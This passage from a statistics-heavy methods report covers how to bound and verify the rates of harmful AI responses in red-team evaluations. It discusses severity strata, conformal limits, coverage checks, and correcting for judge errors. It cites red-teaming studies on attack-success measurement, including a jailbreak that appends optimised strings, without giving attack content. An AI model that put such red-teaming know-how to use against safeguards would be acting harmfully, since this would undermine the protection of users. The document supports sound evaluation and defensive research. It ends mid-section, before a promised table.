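Evaluators who can't collect more high-severity prompts can use information from the other strata, but this weakens the guarantee for the high-severity stratum. The table shows three ways to do this for that stratum in the example.

| Method | 90% limit | 95% limit | 99% limit | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration | 0 | 0 | 20 | high-severity prompts |
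| Merging with medium severity | 0 | 1 | 12 | medium and high severity together |
| Halfway to the single limit | 0 | 1 | 16 | the whole pool, at a weaker level |
| Equal-weight average over strata | 0 | 1 | 20 | the average of the three strata |

Merging strata is the simplest option. The medium and high strata together have 120 prompts, enough for a finite 99% limit. But high-severity prompts are only a quarter of the merged group, so if all the misses fell on them, their miss rate would be four times the nominal rate. A 99% limit could then have only 96% coverage for high-severity prompts, which may be acceptable, but a 90% limit could have only 60%, which probably isn't.

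Boruah tested how well a guarantee for large groups carries over to smaller ones by calibrating on quarters of the data and measuring coverage on eighths. On a superconductor data set, after allowing for chance, coverage was 0.6 percentage points below the method's overall coverage in the worst quarter and 8.5 points below it in the worst eighth. Merging the medium- and high-severity strata could hide a similar gap between them.

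Partial pooling is a more gradual approach. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) interpolates between a group's own threshold and the threshold for all data. The third row of the table shows the halfway point, with 20 in place of the missing 99% limit. An interpolated limit is never lower than the smaller of the two limits it combines, so its overall miss rate is at most the sum of theirs, or 20% for a 90% target. High-severity coverage is not guaranteed if the single limit is the lower of the two. The evaluator must also choose how far to interpolate, and a stratum with no harmful responses provides little information for that choice.

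When a group has no calibration data, its threshold has to come from similar groups. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) predicts how far a class's threshold should be from the common one, using features of the image classifier such as how close the class is to its neighbours. In a test that removed the calibration data for 300 of 1,000 image classes, the method raised coverage of the worst-covered of these classes by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11) at the same average set size. Six of the eight existing methods tested did not change that coverage.

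Octadion and colleagues had to apply the predicted corrections at about a tenth of full strength, because one badly wrong threshold can severely reduce worst-class coverage. On another data set with many rare classes, the method gave no improvement. It also needs at least 11 classes with data to fit its nine features. An evaluator could try a similar method with hundreds of narrow attack topics, but three severity strata are far too few to learn from.

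### Guarantees for a weighted average

Instead of requiring coverage in every stratum, evaluators can require it for an average in which they choose the weights. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do this by ranking all scores together after giving group g a total weight w_g, divided equally among its N_g calibration items. If every group has some calibration data, the resulting threshold satisfies

Σ w_g × (coverage in group g) ≥ 1 − α − max(w_g/N_g).

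The last term corrects for the group with the most weight per item. To reach the full target, the user aims for coverage higher by this amount. In the plant test, this method reached 95% average coverage across species with 4.4 species per prediction set, compared with 263 for separate thresholds. The groups in that paper are outcome classes, but its proof adapts one from an earlier method for groups known in advance.

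In the running example, equal weights of one-third make the correction (1/3)/30, or 1.1 percentage points. For a 90% target, the evaluators therefore need a limit that holds for at least 91.1% of the weighted pool. A limit of 0 holds for 93.3%, so every stratum gets a limit of 0. This is lower than the single limit of 1 because the clean high-severity stratum counts for a third of the average instead of a tenth. The equal weights were meant to protect high-severity prompts, but they make the limit worse for low-severity prompts, where it holds for only 87%. At a 99% target, the correction is larger than the permitted error of one percentage point, so the method gives no limit below 20.

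Average coverage can also meet the target when one group falls short, if the others do well enough. The lowest possible coverage in a group with weight w is 1 − α/w. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), this is 70% for a weight of one-third and 83% for a weight of 0.6, so evaluators can raise a group's minimum coverage by giving it more weight.

Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, choose their weights by severity. They were motivated by industrial inspection, where a rare defect may be the most serious, but they tested the method on public images. In one set, which shows polyps in the bowel, the loss is the share of a polyp that the prediction misses, and the target is an average loss of at most 10%. Very large polyps appeared in 5% of the images and got 65% of the weight.

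| Calibration for polyp images | Average loss | Loss in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 8.3% | 24.9% |
| Severity-weighted average | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Separate threshold for each group | 6.8% | 9.8% |

(The paper's text gives 31.9% where its table has 24.9%.) A single threshold met the target on average but missed it badly for the group that mattered most. Separate thresholds did best on these images, so the weighted average was an unnecessary compromise. The weighted average did better on street scenes grouped by how much road they showed. On those scenes, separate thresholds produced predicted areas averaging 51 times the true ones, compared with 7 times for the weighted average and 3 times for the single threshold.

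Putting a large weight on a rare group requires a large correction. For the polyps, the correction is about 0.65/0.05, or 13, divided by the 401 images in the calculation. That uses up 3.2 of the 10 percentage points of permitted loss even if the method makes no errors.

### More grave prompts

Collecting more grave prompts is the only remedy that strengthens the claim about them without weakening another part of the guarantee. In stratified sampling, evaluators fix the number of prompts from each stratum in advance and weight the results by each stratum's share of the population. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a protocol for safety tests, recommends 120 prompts in each of four strata, ranging from openly harmful requests to benign ones, all sampled before any model responds. With 120 prompts per stratum, a finite 99% limit is possible. If all 120 prompts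 in a stratum were clean, the exact upper limit on its harmful-prompt share would be 2.5% instead of 9.5%.

If the total number of prompts is fixed, the other strata pay for this. Suppose that 90% of users' prompts are of low severity, 9% medium and 1% high. The example's estimate of the harmful-prompt share among users is then

0.90 × 24/180 + 0.09 × 6/90 + 0.01 × 0/30 = 12.6%.

The variance of such an estimate is the sum of each stratum's variance times the square of that stratum's weight, which gives a 95% margin of 4.5 percentage points. Moving 90 prompts from the low stratum to the high one would widen the margin to 6.3 points. An evaluator mainly concerned with grave harms should usually accept the wider margin.

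Oversampling some strata doesn't affect limits calculated separately for each stratum, because each limit uses only prompts from its own stratum. But it invalidates a single limit for users' prompts, because the calibration pool no longer matches the mix of prompts users send. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each calibration prompt by its stratum's share of use divided by the number of prompts sampled from that stratum.

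### Weighted totals and joint claims

The margin of 4.5 points relies on the normal approximation, which treats the rate in the clean high-severity stratum as known. Evaluators can avoid this by computing an exact interval for each stratum, multiplying its endpoints by the stratum's weight, and adding up the lower and upper endpoints separately. To guarantee at least 95% confidence for the total, the stratum intervals must all contain their true rates at the same time in at least 95% of repeated samples.

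With three separate 95% intervals, the chance that all three are right can be below 95%. If their errors are independent, it is 0.95³, or 86%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of intervals, so each of the three may be wrong at most 1.67% of the time. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

| Stratum | Share of users' prompts | Prompts that drew harm | Exact 98.3% interval |
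|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 90% | 24 of 180 | 7.9% to 20.5% |
| Medium severity | 9% | 6 of 90 | 1.9% to 15.7% |
| High severity | 1% | 0 of 30 | 0% to 14.8% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 12.6% (weighted) | 7.3% to 20.0% |

The interval for the total has at least 95% confidence. The normal approximation gives a narrower interval, 8.1% to 17.1%, but doesn't guarantee that confidence level. With the corrected intervals, the evaluators can publish the total and all three stratum rates as a joint claim.

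Adding the ends of the three intervals is safe but gives a wider interval than necessary, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at the top of their intervals at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark that gives a tighter interval and is a better choice when only the total matters. To rule out a given total, the method tests every combination of stratum rates that would produce it and multiplies the evidence from the strata.

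Health statisticians have the same problem when they adjust death rates for age, since the adjusted rate is a weighted sum of counts that may be very small. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, note that no exact interval is known for a weighted sum of Poisson counts. They recommend the Fay–Feuer interval as the cautious choice because it kept at least 95% coverage in every setting they tried, though nobody has proved that it always will. Three narrower versions sometimes fell below 95%. The Fay–Feuer method calculates the upper limit by adding one imaginary event to the stratum with the most weight per observation, so the limit is positive even when the total is zero. In the example, the method gives an interval of 8.2% to 18.5%.

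These totals depend almost entirely on the low-severity stratum. Even if the high-severity share were at the top of its interval, it would add only 0.15 percentage points. A total weighted by use therefore can't support a claim about severe harms, however good its interval is. Evaluators have to publish the high-severity interval beside it.

The correction grows with the number of claims. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a language-model evaluation with three strata and five runs, divides its permitted error of 5% by 15. Dividing by 15 would raise the one-sided upper limit for 0 harmful outputs in 30 prompts from 9.5% to 17%. An evaluator can avoid most of this increase by naming the high-severity limit in advance as the main claim and presenting the others as secondary. Conformal limits for the next prompt don't need this correction, since that prompt belongs to only one stratum.

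## Whether a small pool can show that coverage holds

Evaluators who publish a separate limit for each severity stratum may want to check the limits on prompts that were not used to set them. Sceptics object that a stratum with a few dozen prompts is too small for this, because chance alone moves the observed coverage by more than the shortfalls that matter. The arithmetic mostly supports this objection, but a small check can still catch very large shortfalls.

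### A check by stratum

The usual check has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts in each stratum at random into a calibration part and a test part.
2. Compute the stratum's limit from the calibration part alone.
3. For each test prompt, record a hit if its harmful count is at or below the limit, and a miss otherwise.
4. Count the hits in each stratum and put an exact binomial interval on the hit rate.

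Once the limit is fixed, each independent test prompt counts as an independent trial, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues prefer it to the usual approximation when coverage is close to 100%.

Suppose a random split divides the running example roughly in half. The separate 90% limits stay at 1, 0 and 0, and the test half gives these results.

| Stratum | Limit | Hits | Hit rate | Exact 95% interval |
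|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 1 | 84 of 90 | 93% | 86% to 98% |
| Medium severity | 0 | 42 of 45 | 93% | 82% to 99% |
| High severity | 0 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |

All three intervals include 90%, so the check shows no failure, but they also include values well below 90%. Even the perfect score for high severity is compatible with a true coverage of 79%.

Confirming that coverage is at least 90% is harder than failing to find a problem. For 95% one-sided confidence, the evaluators need 29 hits in 29 test prompts, 45 in 46 or 59 in 61. With 30 test prompts, all 30 must be hits, and a limit with a true coverage of 95% would achieve that only 21% of the time. A conformal limit is designed to have coverage only slightly above its target, so the evaluators will usually be unable to confirm its coverage even when it works as intended.

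### What the check can detect

If true coverage is 90%, the hit rate among 30 test prompts will be 80% or lower about 7% of the time. An observed rate of 80% is therefore weak evidence of a problem. To tell 90% coverage from 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, the normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

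The multiplier 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the power, or chance of detection. The next table gives the power of the exact test, which flags a stratum only if 90% coverage would produce at least as many misses as observed no more than 5% of the time.

| Test prompts | Misses needed to flag | Power if true coverage is 80% | Power if true coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 16% | 48% |
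| 30 | 7 | 39% | 84% |
| 45 | 9 | 56% | 95% |
| 70 | 12 | 77% | over 99% |
| 90 | 15 | 82% | over 99% |

With 15 high-severity test prompts, the evaluators would fail to detect that coverage was only 80% about five times in six. Detecting smaller shortfalls takes far more data, about 250 test prompts to tell 90% coverage from 85% and about 790 to tell 99% from 98%.

Holding out test prompts leaves fewer for calibration, which weakens the coverage claim in a stratum this small. As calculated earlier, setting the limit at the largest count among all 30 high-severity prompts gives 95% confidence of at least 90.5% coverage, without any test. If the evaluators calibrate on 15 prompts and the limit covers all 15 of the others, the test supports a claim of only 82% coverage at the same confidence. Testing on new prompts from another source is more useful, because the conformal guarantee assumes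 that future prompts are exchangeable with the old ones, and randomly splitting one pool can't test that assumption.

### Luck in the limit and in the test

A low hit rate can result from an unlucky test sample or an unlucky calibration set. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) bounds these two sources of error separately, with one term for the calibration cutoff and another for the subgroup's test sample. The exact binomial interval accounts only for sampling error in the test sample, so it describes the coverage of one particular limit but does not show whether the method that produced it is sound.

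Suppose the evaluators use 30 calibration prompts to set a valid 90% limit, whose coverage follows the beta distribution described earlier, and test it on 30 more prompts. The chance that the hit rate is 80% or lower is 13%, compared with 7% for a limit whose coverage is exactly 90%.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) studies language models that stop computing early on easy inputs. In a text-classification task, Habib and Shihab calibrated separately on a group of hard cases, with 72 cases for calibration and 82 for testing. The prediction sets contained the right label in 66 of the 82 test cases, or 80.5%, against a target of 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, 71% to 88%, excludes the target.

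If the coverage of those sets were exactly 90%, 66 or fewer hits would occur less than 1% of the time. Allowing for chance variation in the 72 calibration cases raises that figure to about 4%. Habib and Shihab call the result compatible with their guarantee, which puts coverage above 84.2% in 95% of calibration sets. That is fair, but coverage for a user of this particular set of predictions is still very likely below 90%. The group was also the worst of the three hard groups they tested, and the worst of several results tends to look bad by chance alone.

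### The lowest of several strata

Evaluators tend to report the stratum with the lowest hit rate, since the danger seems greatest there. The lowest of several noisy rates is on average below the true rate, even if coverage is the same in every stratum. The table assumes 90% coverage and 30 test prompts in every stratum. Its last column also accounts for random variation from calibrating each stratum on 30 prompts.

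| Strata | Average lowest hit rate | Chance that the lowest is 80% or less | Same, with calibration luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 85% | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 81% | 53% | 74% |

An evaluator with unequal strata can find the corresponding figures by simulation. For each stratum, the evaluator draws a coverage from its beta distribution, then draws a number of hits from a binomial distribution with that coverage and the stratum's actual number of test prompts. The evaluator records the lowest hit rate across the strata and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The recorded rates form the null distribution, which shows how the lowest rate varies when nothing is wrong. An observed lowest rate is evidence of a failure if it falls below, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

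### A correction applied to five data sets

Boruah applied a correction of this kind to seven ways of making 90% prediction intervals. The five data sets covered steel fatigue, concrete strength, the band gaps of materials, superconductors and, as a control from outside materials science, California house prices. Boruah split each data set at random 50 times, using 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. In each split, Boruah measured how far coverage in the worst quarter of the predicted values fell below the method's overall coverage. Boruah then used a simulation with 40,000 draws to estimate the shortfall expected from chance.

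The reference point is each method's own overall coverage, because otherwise a method whose coverage is too low everywhere would also appear uneven. Uncalibrated quantile regression covered only 77% of the steel cases overall. After the correction for chance, its worst quarter fell 6.5 percentage points short of that 77%, but 19.8 points short of the 90% target.

The middle columns of the next table are for the steel data, which had only 88 test cases per split. A split is flagged if its shortfall is larger than 95% of the simulated shortfalls, and a method fails on a data set if more than half of the splits are flagged.

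| Method | Worst-quarter shortfall (points) | Expected by chance | Left over | Splits flagged | Data sets failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conformal threshold for all | 17.7 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 60% | 4 of 5 |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 16.1 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Gaussian process | 15.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 38% | 3 of 5 |
| Quantile regression, calibrated | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 24% | 1 of 5 |
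| Separate thresholds, no small-sample correction | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 18% | 0 of 2 |
| Separate threshold per quarter | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 12% | 0 of 5 |
| Width scaled by predicted difficulty | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4% | 3 of 5 |

After the correction, the single threshold still fails on every data set except concrete. Two conclusions from Boruah's earlier study of the steel data no longer hold. That study treated calibrated quantile regression as a failure, but chance explains about half of the method's shortfall on the steel data. It also grouped scaling by difficulty with the successful methods, but that method fails on the three largest data sets. The Gaussian process failed on the same three, but its result is hard to interpret because Boruah trained it on only 2,000 cases there to save computing time. The correction hardly matters on the two largest data sets, where chance accounts for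 only about one point of shortfall.

Boruah also concludes that even separate thresholds leave a small real shortfall, since the leftover is above zero on all five data sets. This seems doubtful because the simulation gives every quarter a fixed coverage, which leaves out the chance variation in coverage that comes from calibration. With as many calibration cases as test cases, that variation nearly doubles the variance of a quarter's hit rate and should raise the expected shortfall by about 40%, which would account for most of the leftover on each data set.

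Small groups can also make a method look better than it is. In Boruah's finer check, which split the data into eighths, separate thresholds failed on the three largest data sets and passed on the two smallest. Some of the eighths in the steel data held a single test case, so the pass there is very weak evidence of coverage.

### What zeros do to the check

In red-team data, most hits come from prompts that produced no harmful outputs. Any upper limit covers a count of zero, so these hits are not evidence of how well the limit works when harmful outputs occur. In the test half of the running example, 141 of the 150 prompts are hits, and 135 of those produced no harmful outputs.

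| Stratum | Hits among all test prompts | Hits among harmful prompts | Exact 95% interval for harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 84 of 90 | 6 of 12 | 21% to 79% |
| Medium severity | 42 of 45 | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| High severity | 15 of 15 | 0 of 0 | none |

The low- and medium-severity strata have the same overall hit rate of 93%, but the intervals cover half of the harmful prompts in the low stratum and none in the medium stratum. The medium result needed no test, because a limit of 0 misses every harmful prompt by definition. There is nothing to report for high severity. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% among harmful prompts would take about 70 harmful test prompts, or about 700 test prompts overall at the example's 10% share of harmful prompts. The medium stratum alone would need about 1,050.

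Forecasters of war deaths face the same difficulty, since most places have no deaths in most months. In *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024), intervals from bootstrap and parametric methods came close to the 90% target overall, but they covered the zeros far too often and the other counts too rarely. Calibrating separately by size of outcome, much like the remedy described earlier for harmful prompts, corrected both errors but widened the intervals.

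Zeros can also break a calibration method. In the band-gap data that Boruah used, 53% of the values were exactly zero. The correction that calibrates quantile regression was zero in all 50 splits, so the calibrated intervals were identical to the uncalibrated ones. This was the only data set on which the calibrated version failed. A red-team pool with 90% zeros could have the same problem.

Low coverage among harmful prompts does not prove that an interval fails its guarantee. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, warn against grouping cases by their outcomes. Their example is an interval between two percentiles of a normal distribution. It has exactly the promised coverage but misses every extreme value, so its coverage is zero in a group made up of extreme values. Likewise, if 8% of prompts draw harmful outputs and no feature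 predicts which, a limit of 0 has 92% coverage for any prompt and none among the harmful ones. Evaluators should still publish coverage among harmful prompts, since safety depends on it, but they should not present it as a test of the method's validity.

### Searching for weak spots

Checking coverage by severity finds only failures that vary with severity. Braun and colleagues propose metrics for detecting failures that vary with any feature of the cases. They train a classifier to predict, from the features alone, whether each interval will be a hit. If coverage is 90% for every kind of case, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance of a hit. If a classifier does do better, the size of its improvement is the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT.

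Their recommended version, L₁-ERT, estimates the average distance between true coverage and the target. For a 90% target, the classifier only has to guess whether each case has coverage above or below 90%. If it guesses above, the case scores +0.1 when the interval contains the true value and −0.9 when it doesn't. If it guesses below, the signs are reversed. L₁-ERT is the average score over all cases.

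Suppose a fifth of prompts have 60% coverage, the rest have 97.5%, and the classifier separates them perfectly. The average score would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.12, which matches the average coverage error of 12 percentage points. The other versions use squared error or logarithmic loss, and each can be split into a part for coverage that is too low and a part for coverage that is too high. Braun and colleagues score each case with a classifier trained on other cases, so that memorising the data doesn't improve the score.

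The comparison of the metrics used artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. One set of intervals had the same width for every case, and its true average coverage error was 9.8 points. The other set had exactly the right coverage everywhere. The table gives the results for 1,500 test cases and a 90% target.

| Metric | Single-width intervals | Correct intervals |
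|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT, average coverage error | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| CovGap, average error over clusters of similar cases | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Lowest coverage in any slice of the feature space | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The clusters hardly distinguish the two sets of intervals. The search over slices shows a serious failure in both, because it picks the worst of many slices and some look bad by chance. In this test, it still overstated the failure with 50,000 cases.

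The poor results for clusters are weak evidence about severity strata, because an algorithm formed the clusters from eight features, seven of them irrelevant, whereas evaluators choose strata for a reason. Chance exaggerates the error in averages over groups, as it does in the minimum. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, average the absolute coverage errors of groups, weighted by the number of test cases in each. If every group had a true coverage of exactly 90% and 30 test cases, this average would still be about 4 percentage points.

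ERT is also limited in a small red-team pool, because a weak classifier gives an estimate that is too low. A value near zero can therefore mean either even coverage or too little data. The test half of the running example has only nine misses for a classifier to learn from. Braun and colleagues tested ERT only on tables of numerical and categorical features, and they suggest using a strong text classifier for text.

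### Repeated splits, cross-validation and simulation

A single random split may give an unusually high or low hit rate by chance, so researchers often repeat the split. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) holds out a share of each subgroup, builds prediction sets from the remainder, and averages the hit rates over many such splits. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in how the pool is split, but not in which prompts the pool contains, because every split reuses the same prompts.

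All 30 prompts in the high-severity stratum have a count of zero, so every split into halves gives 15 hits in 15. A thousand splits give 15,000 hits in 15,000. An evaluator who treated these as independent would claim coverage of at least 99.98%, even though they all come from the same 30 prompts.

For a fixed limit, the value of further splits is easy to calculate. If one split's hit rate has variance σ² and any two splits have correlation ρ, the average over B splits has variance

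σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B].

If two random test sets each contain a fifth of the data, they share about a fifth of their cases, which makes ρ about 0.2. Fifty such splits reduce the variance only as much as 4.6 independent test sets would. Boruah used test sets of this size and acknowledges that the published intervals are too narrow because the 50 splits overlap.

Recalibrating in every split makes the average even less informative about overall coverage. A random split makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, whatever population they came from. If no scores are tied, the average hit rate over all possible splits must equal k/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the rank of the threshold. For the steel data, with 87 calibration cases, that is 80/88, or 90.9%. Boruah observed 91.2%. This result confirms that the code works, but any data without ties would have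 given the same one. The same holds within each stratum if the strata have separate thresholds. Repeated splits can still show that a single threshold has uneven coverage across the strata of a pool, because the average for each stratum is not fixed in advance.

Cross-validation divides the pool into parts and tests each part against a limit calibrated on the others. Each prompt is tested exactly once, so the high-severity stratum contributes 30 results instead of 15. The limits share most of their calibration prompts, so the results are not quite independent and the exact binomial interval is only approximate. The outcome is also partly fixed in advance. If each part is a single prompt and no scores are tied, the k prompts with the lowest scores are always hits and the rest are always misses.

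Evaluators can simulate as many new prompts as they want from a fitted model and find the true coverage of every limit, but the results hold only for that model. In pools simulated from the beta-binomial that matches the running example's mean and variance, the single 90% limit would be 0 about 95% of the time. If the beta-binomial is instead fitted by maximum likelihood, it predicts fewer zeros, and the limit would be 0 only about half the time. Both fits are reasonable, and 300 prompts are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

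## Wrong labels and unrepresentative prompts

The intervals described so far account for random variation in which prompts the evaluators drew and how the model answered them. They assume that the judge labelled every response correctly and that the prompts resemble those the claim is about. If either assumption is badly wrong, the resulting error may be larger than the sampling error.

### False flags at a low harm rate

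A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the model's true harm rate is 0.1%. Of 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless responses, or 999. The judge therefore flags 1.1% of responses, and only 8% of its flags are right.

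If the responses are independent, the usual 95% interval for the share flagged is 1.02% to 1.15%. The true harm rate is about a tenth of the share flagged, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

False flags distort the harmful-prompt share more than the harm rate, because one false flag among a prompt's 20 responses is enough to count the prompt as harmful. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% would produce about 15 false flags among the 6,000 responses, spread over about 14 prompts. Exactly 14 prompts in the pool have a single flagged response. If all 14 flags were false alarms, the harmful-prompt share would be 5.3% instead of 10%, which is below the exact interval of 7% to 14%. The harm rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.8%.

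### Correcting the count

If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, they can work back from the share of responses flagged, p, to the harm rate θ. Flags come from harmful responses that the judge caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

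In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity greatly changes the result. The corrected rate would be 0.21% with a specificity of 99.1%, and slightly below zero with 98.9%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. Evaluators estimate those rates from responses that humans have also labelled. With n judged responses, m₀ human-labelled harmless ones and m₁ human-labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

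[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When θ is close to zero, the last term in the bracket almost vanishes and the middle one dominates. Suppose the evaluators have 100,000 judged responses and estimate the error rates from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adds a few imaginary labels to avoid zero variances. In this example it runs from 0% to 0.72%, and more judged responses would hardly narrow it.

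The correction has also failed in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 labelled cases. The corrected rate is therefore negative whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases, and the researchers set it to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer transactions in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

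Testing a threshold instead of estimating a rate has the same difficulty, because the test also depends on the judge's false-alarm rate, which evaluators have to estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share flagged. For a 0.5% limit and the judge above, whose false-alarm rate is 1%, the converted limit is 1% + 0.89 × 0.5%, or 1.45%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised scope, reports the violations that software can verify and the judge's uncorrected estimate as its main results. It reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, which seems appropriate when harm is rare.

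### Adding human labels

The most direct remedy is for people to review every flag and a random sample of the unflagged responses. In the example, reviewers would confirm 90 of the 1,089 flags. If they also read 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged responses and found no harm, the exact 95% upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged responses would be 0.3%, or about 296 responses. The harm rate among the 100,000 responses would then be between 0.09% and 0.39%.

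This takes 2,089 human labels and no estimate of the judge's accuracy, but it assumes that the reviewers are right. If the reviewers had labelled 2,089 random responses, they would have found about two harmful ones, for an exact interval of 0.01% to 0.35%. Reviewing the flags therefore mainly raises the lower end of the interval. To reduce the upper end, the reviewers have to read more of the responses that the judge passed. They can read every response in a small stratum of grave prompts, such as the high-severity stratum in the running example, which has only 600 responses.

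Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human labels with many labels from a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version, PPI++, which estimates the harm rate as

human rate + λ × (share flagged among all responses − share flagged in the human-labelled sample).

If the human-labelled sample has, by chance, too few flags, it probably has too few harmful responses too, so the second term raises the estimate. The evaluators choose λ to minimise the variance. Setting λ to zero removes the judge's influence, while setting it to 1, as in the original method, would give the estimate in the example ten times the variance of one from human labels alone.

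The next table shows how many human labels each method needs for the same precision, relative to using human labels alone. It assumes random sampling, unlimited labels from the judge, and the same judge sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%.

| True harm rate | Responses flagged | Flags that are right | Human labels, Rogan-Gladen | Human labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.25 times | 0.20 times |
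| 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 1.4 times | 0.58 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% | 13 times | 0.93 times |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 125 times | 0.99 times |

At a harm rate of 10%, the judge saves most of the human labeling. At 0.1%, PPI++ saves 7% of it, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the judge. A judge helps with rare harms only if its false-alarm rate is well below the harm rate. With a specificity of 99.99% (a false-alarm rate of 0.01%), PPI++ would save about 80% of the labeling at a harm rate of 0.1%.

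PPI++ also has the same zero-count problem as the usual error bar. If the evaluators label 1,000 responses and the harm rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them is harmful. In that case the labels show no association between flags and harm, so λ is zero, and the normal approximation gives an estimate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

The published tests of these methods used much more common outcomes. Lee and colleagues used win rates between chatbots. In Fiedler's simulated comparisons of two models' accuracy, PPI++ intervals stayed close to 95% coverage even with poor judges, while Rogan-Gladen intervals often fell short. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) before trusting a corrected estimate. This check is not enough for rare harms, since the example passes it with a J of 0.89.

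Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the labelled responses come from a different mix than the tested ones, if the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI can be biased in that situation, so its labels should come from a random sample of the responses under test. A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In one of Fiedler's case studies, on biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of Rogan-Gladen error rates for both models can then lead evaluators to conclude confidently that the worse model is better.

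### Results that move with the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses to the same attacks with different evaluators, the programs that classify attacks as successful or not. They ran 25 attack categories from Garak, an open-source scanner, on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's own evaluators, which mostly match words and patterns, with a language model, Grok-4.1, that used a general rubric.

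Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Erez and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 categories, Garak's evaluators matched it on 72% of responses and Grok-4.1 matched it on 89%, although Garak's evaluators matched it more often in four categories.

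By one estimate, a category's success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. That figure is more of a maximum than a typical shift, because the margin is the share of labels that differ from the reference, and errors in opposite directions cancel in a rate. The reference is also imperfect, since it disagreed with a human annotator on 14 of 200 responses, an error rate of 7%.

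Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, traced part of the problem to missing definitions of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the evaluator. The researchers then applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same outputs. One researcher also hand-labelled the responses of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to the 520 AdvBench requests under an attack that appends an optimised string of characters, and counted 48 successes in 1,040 responses (4.6%).

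The published error counts are enough to calculate the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of four evaluators against those labels. The last column shows how the same evaluators would perform at a harm rate of 0.1%.

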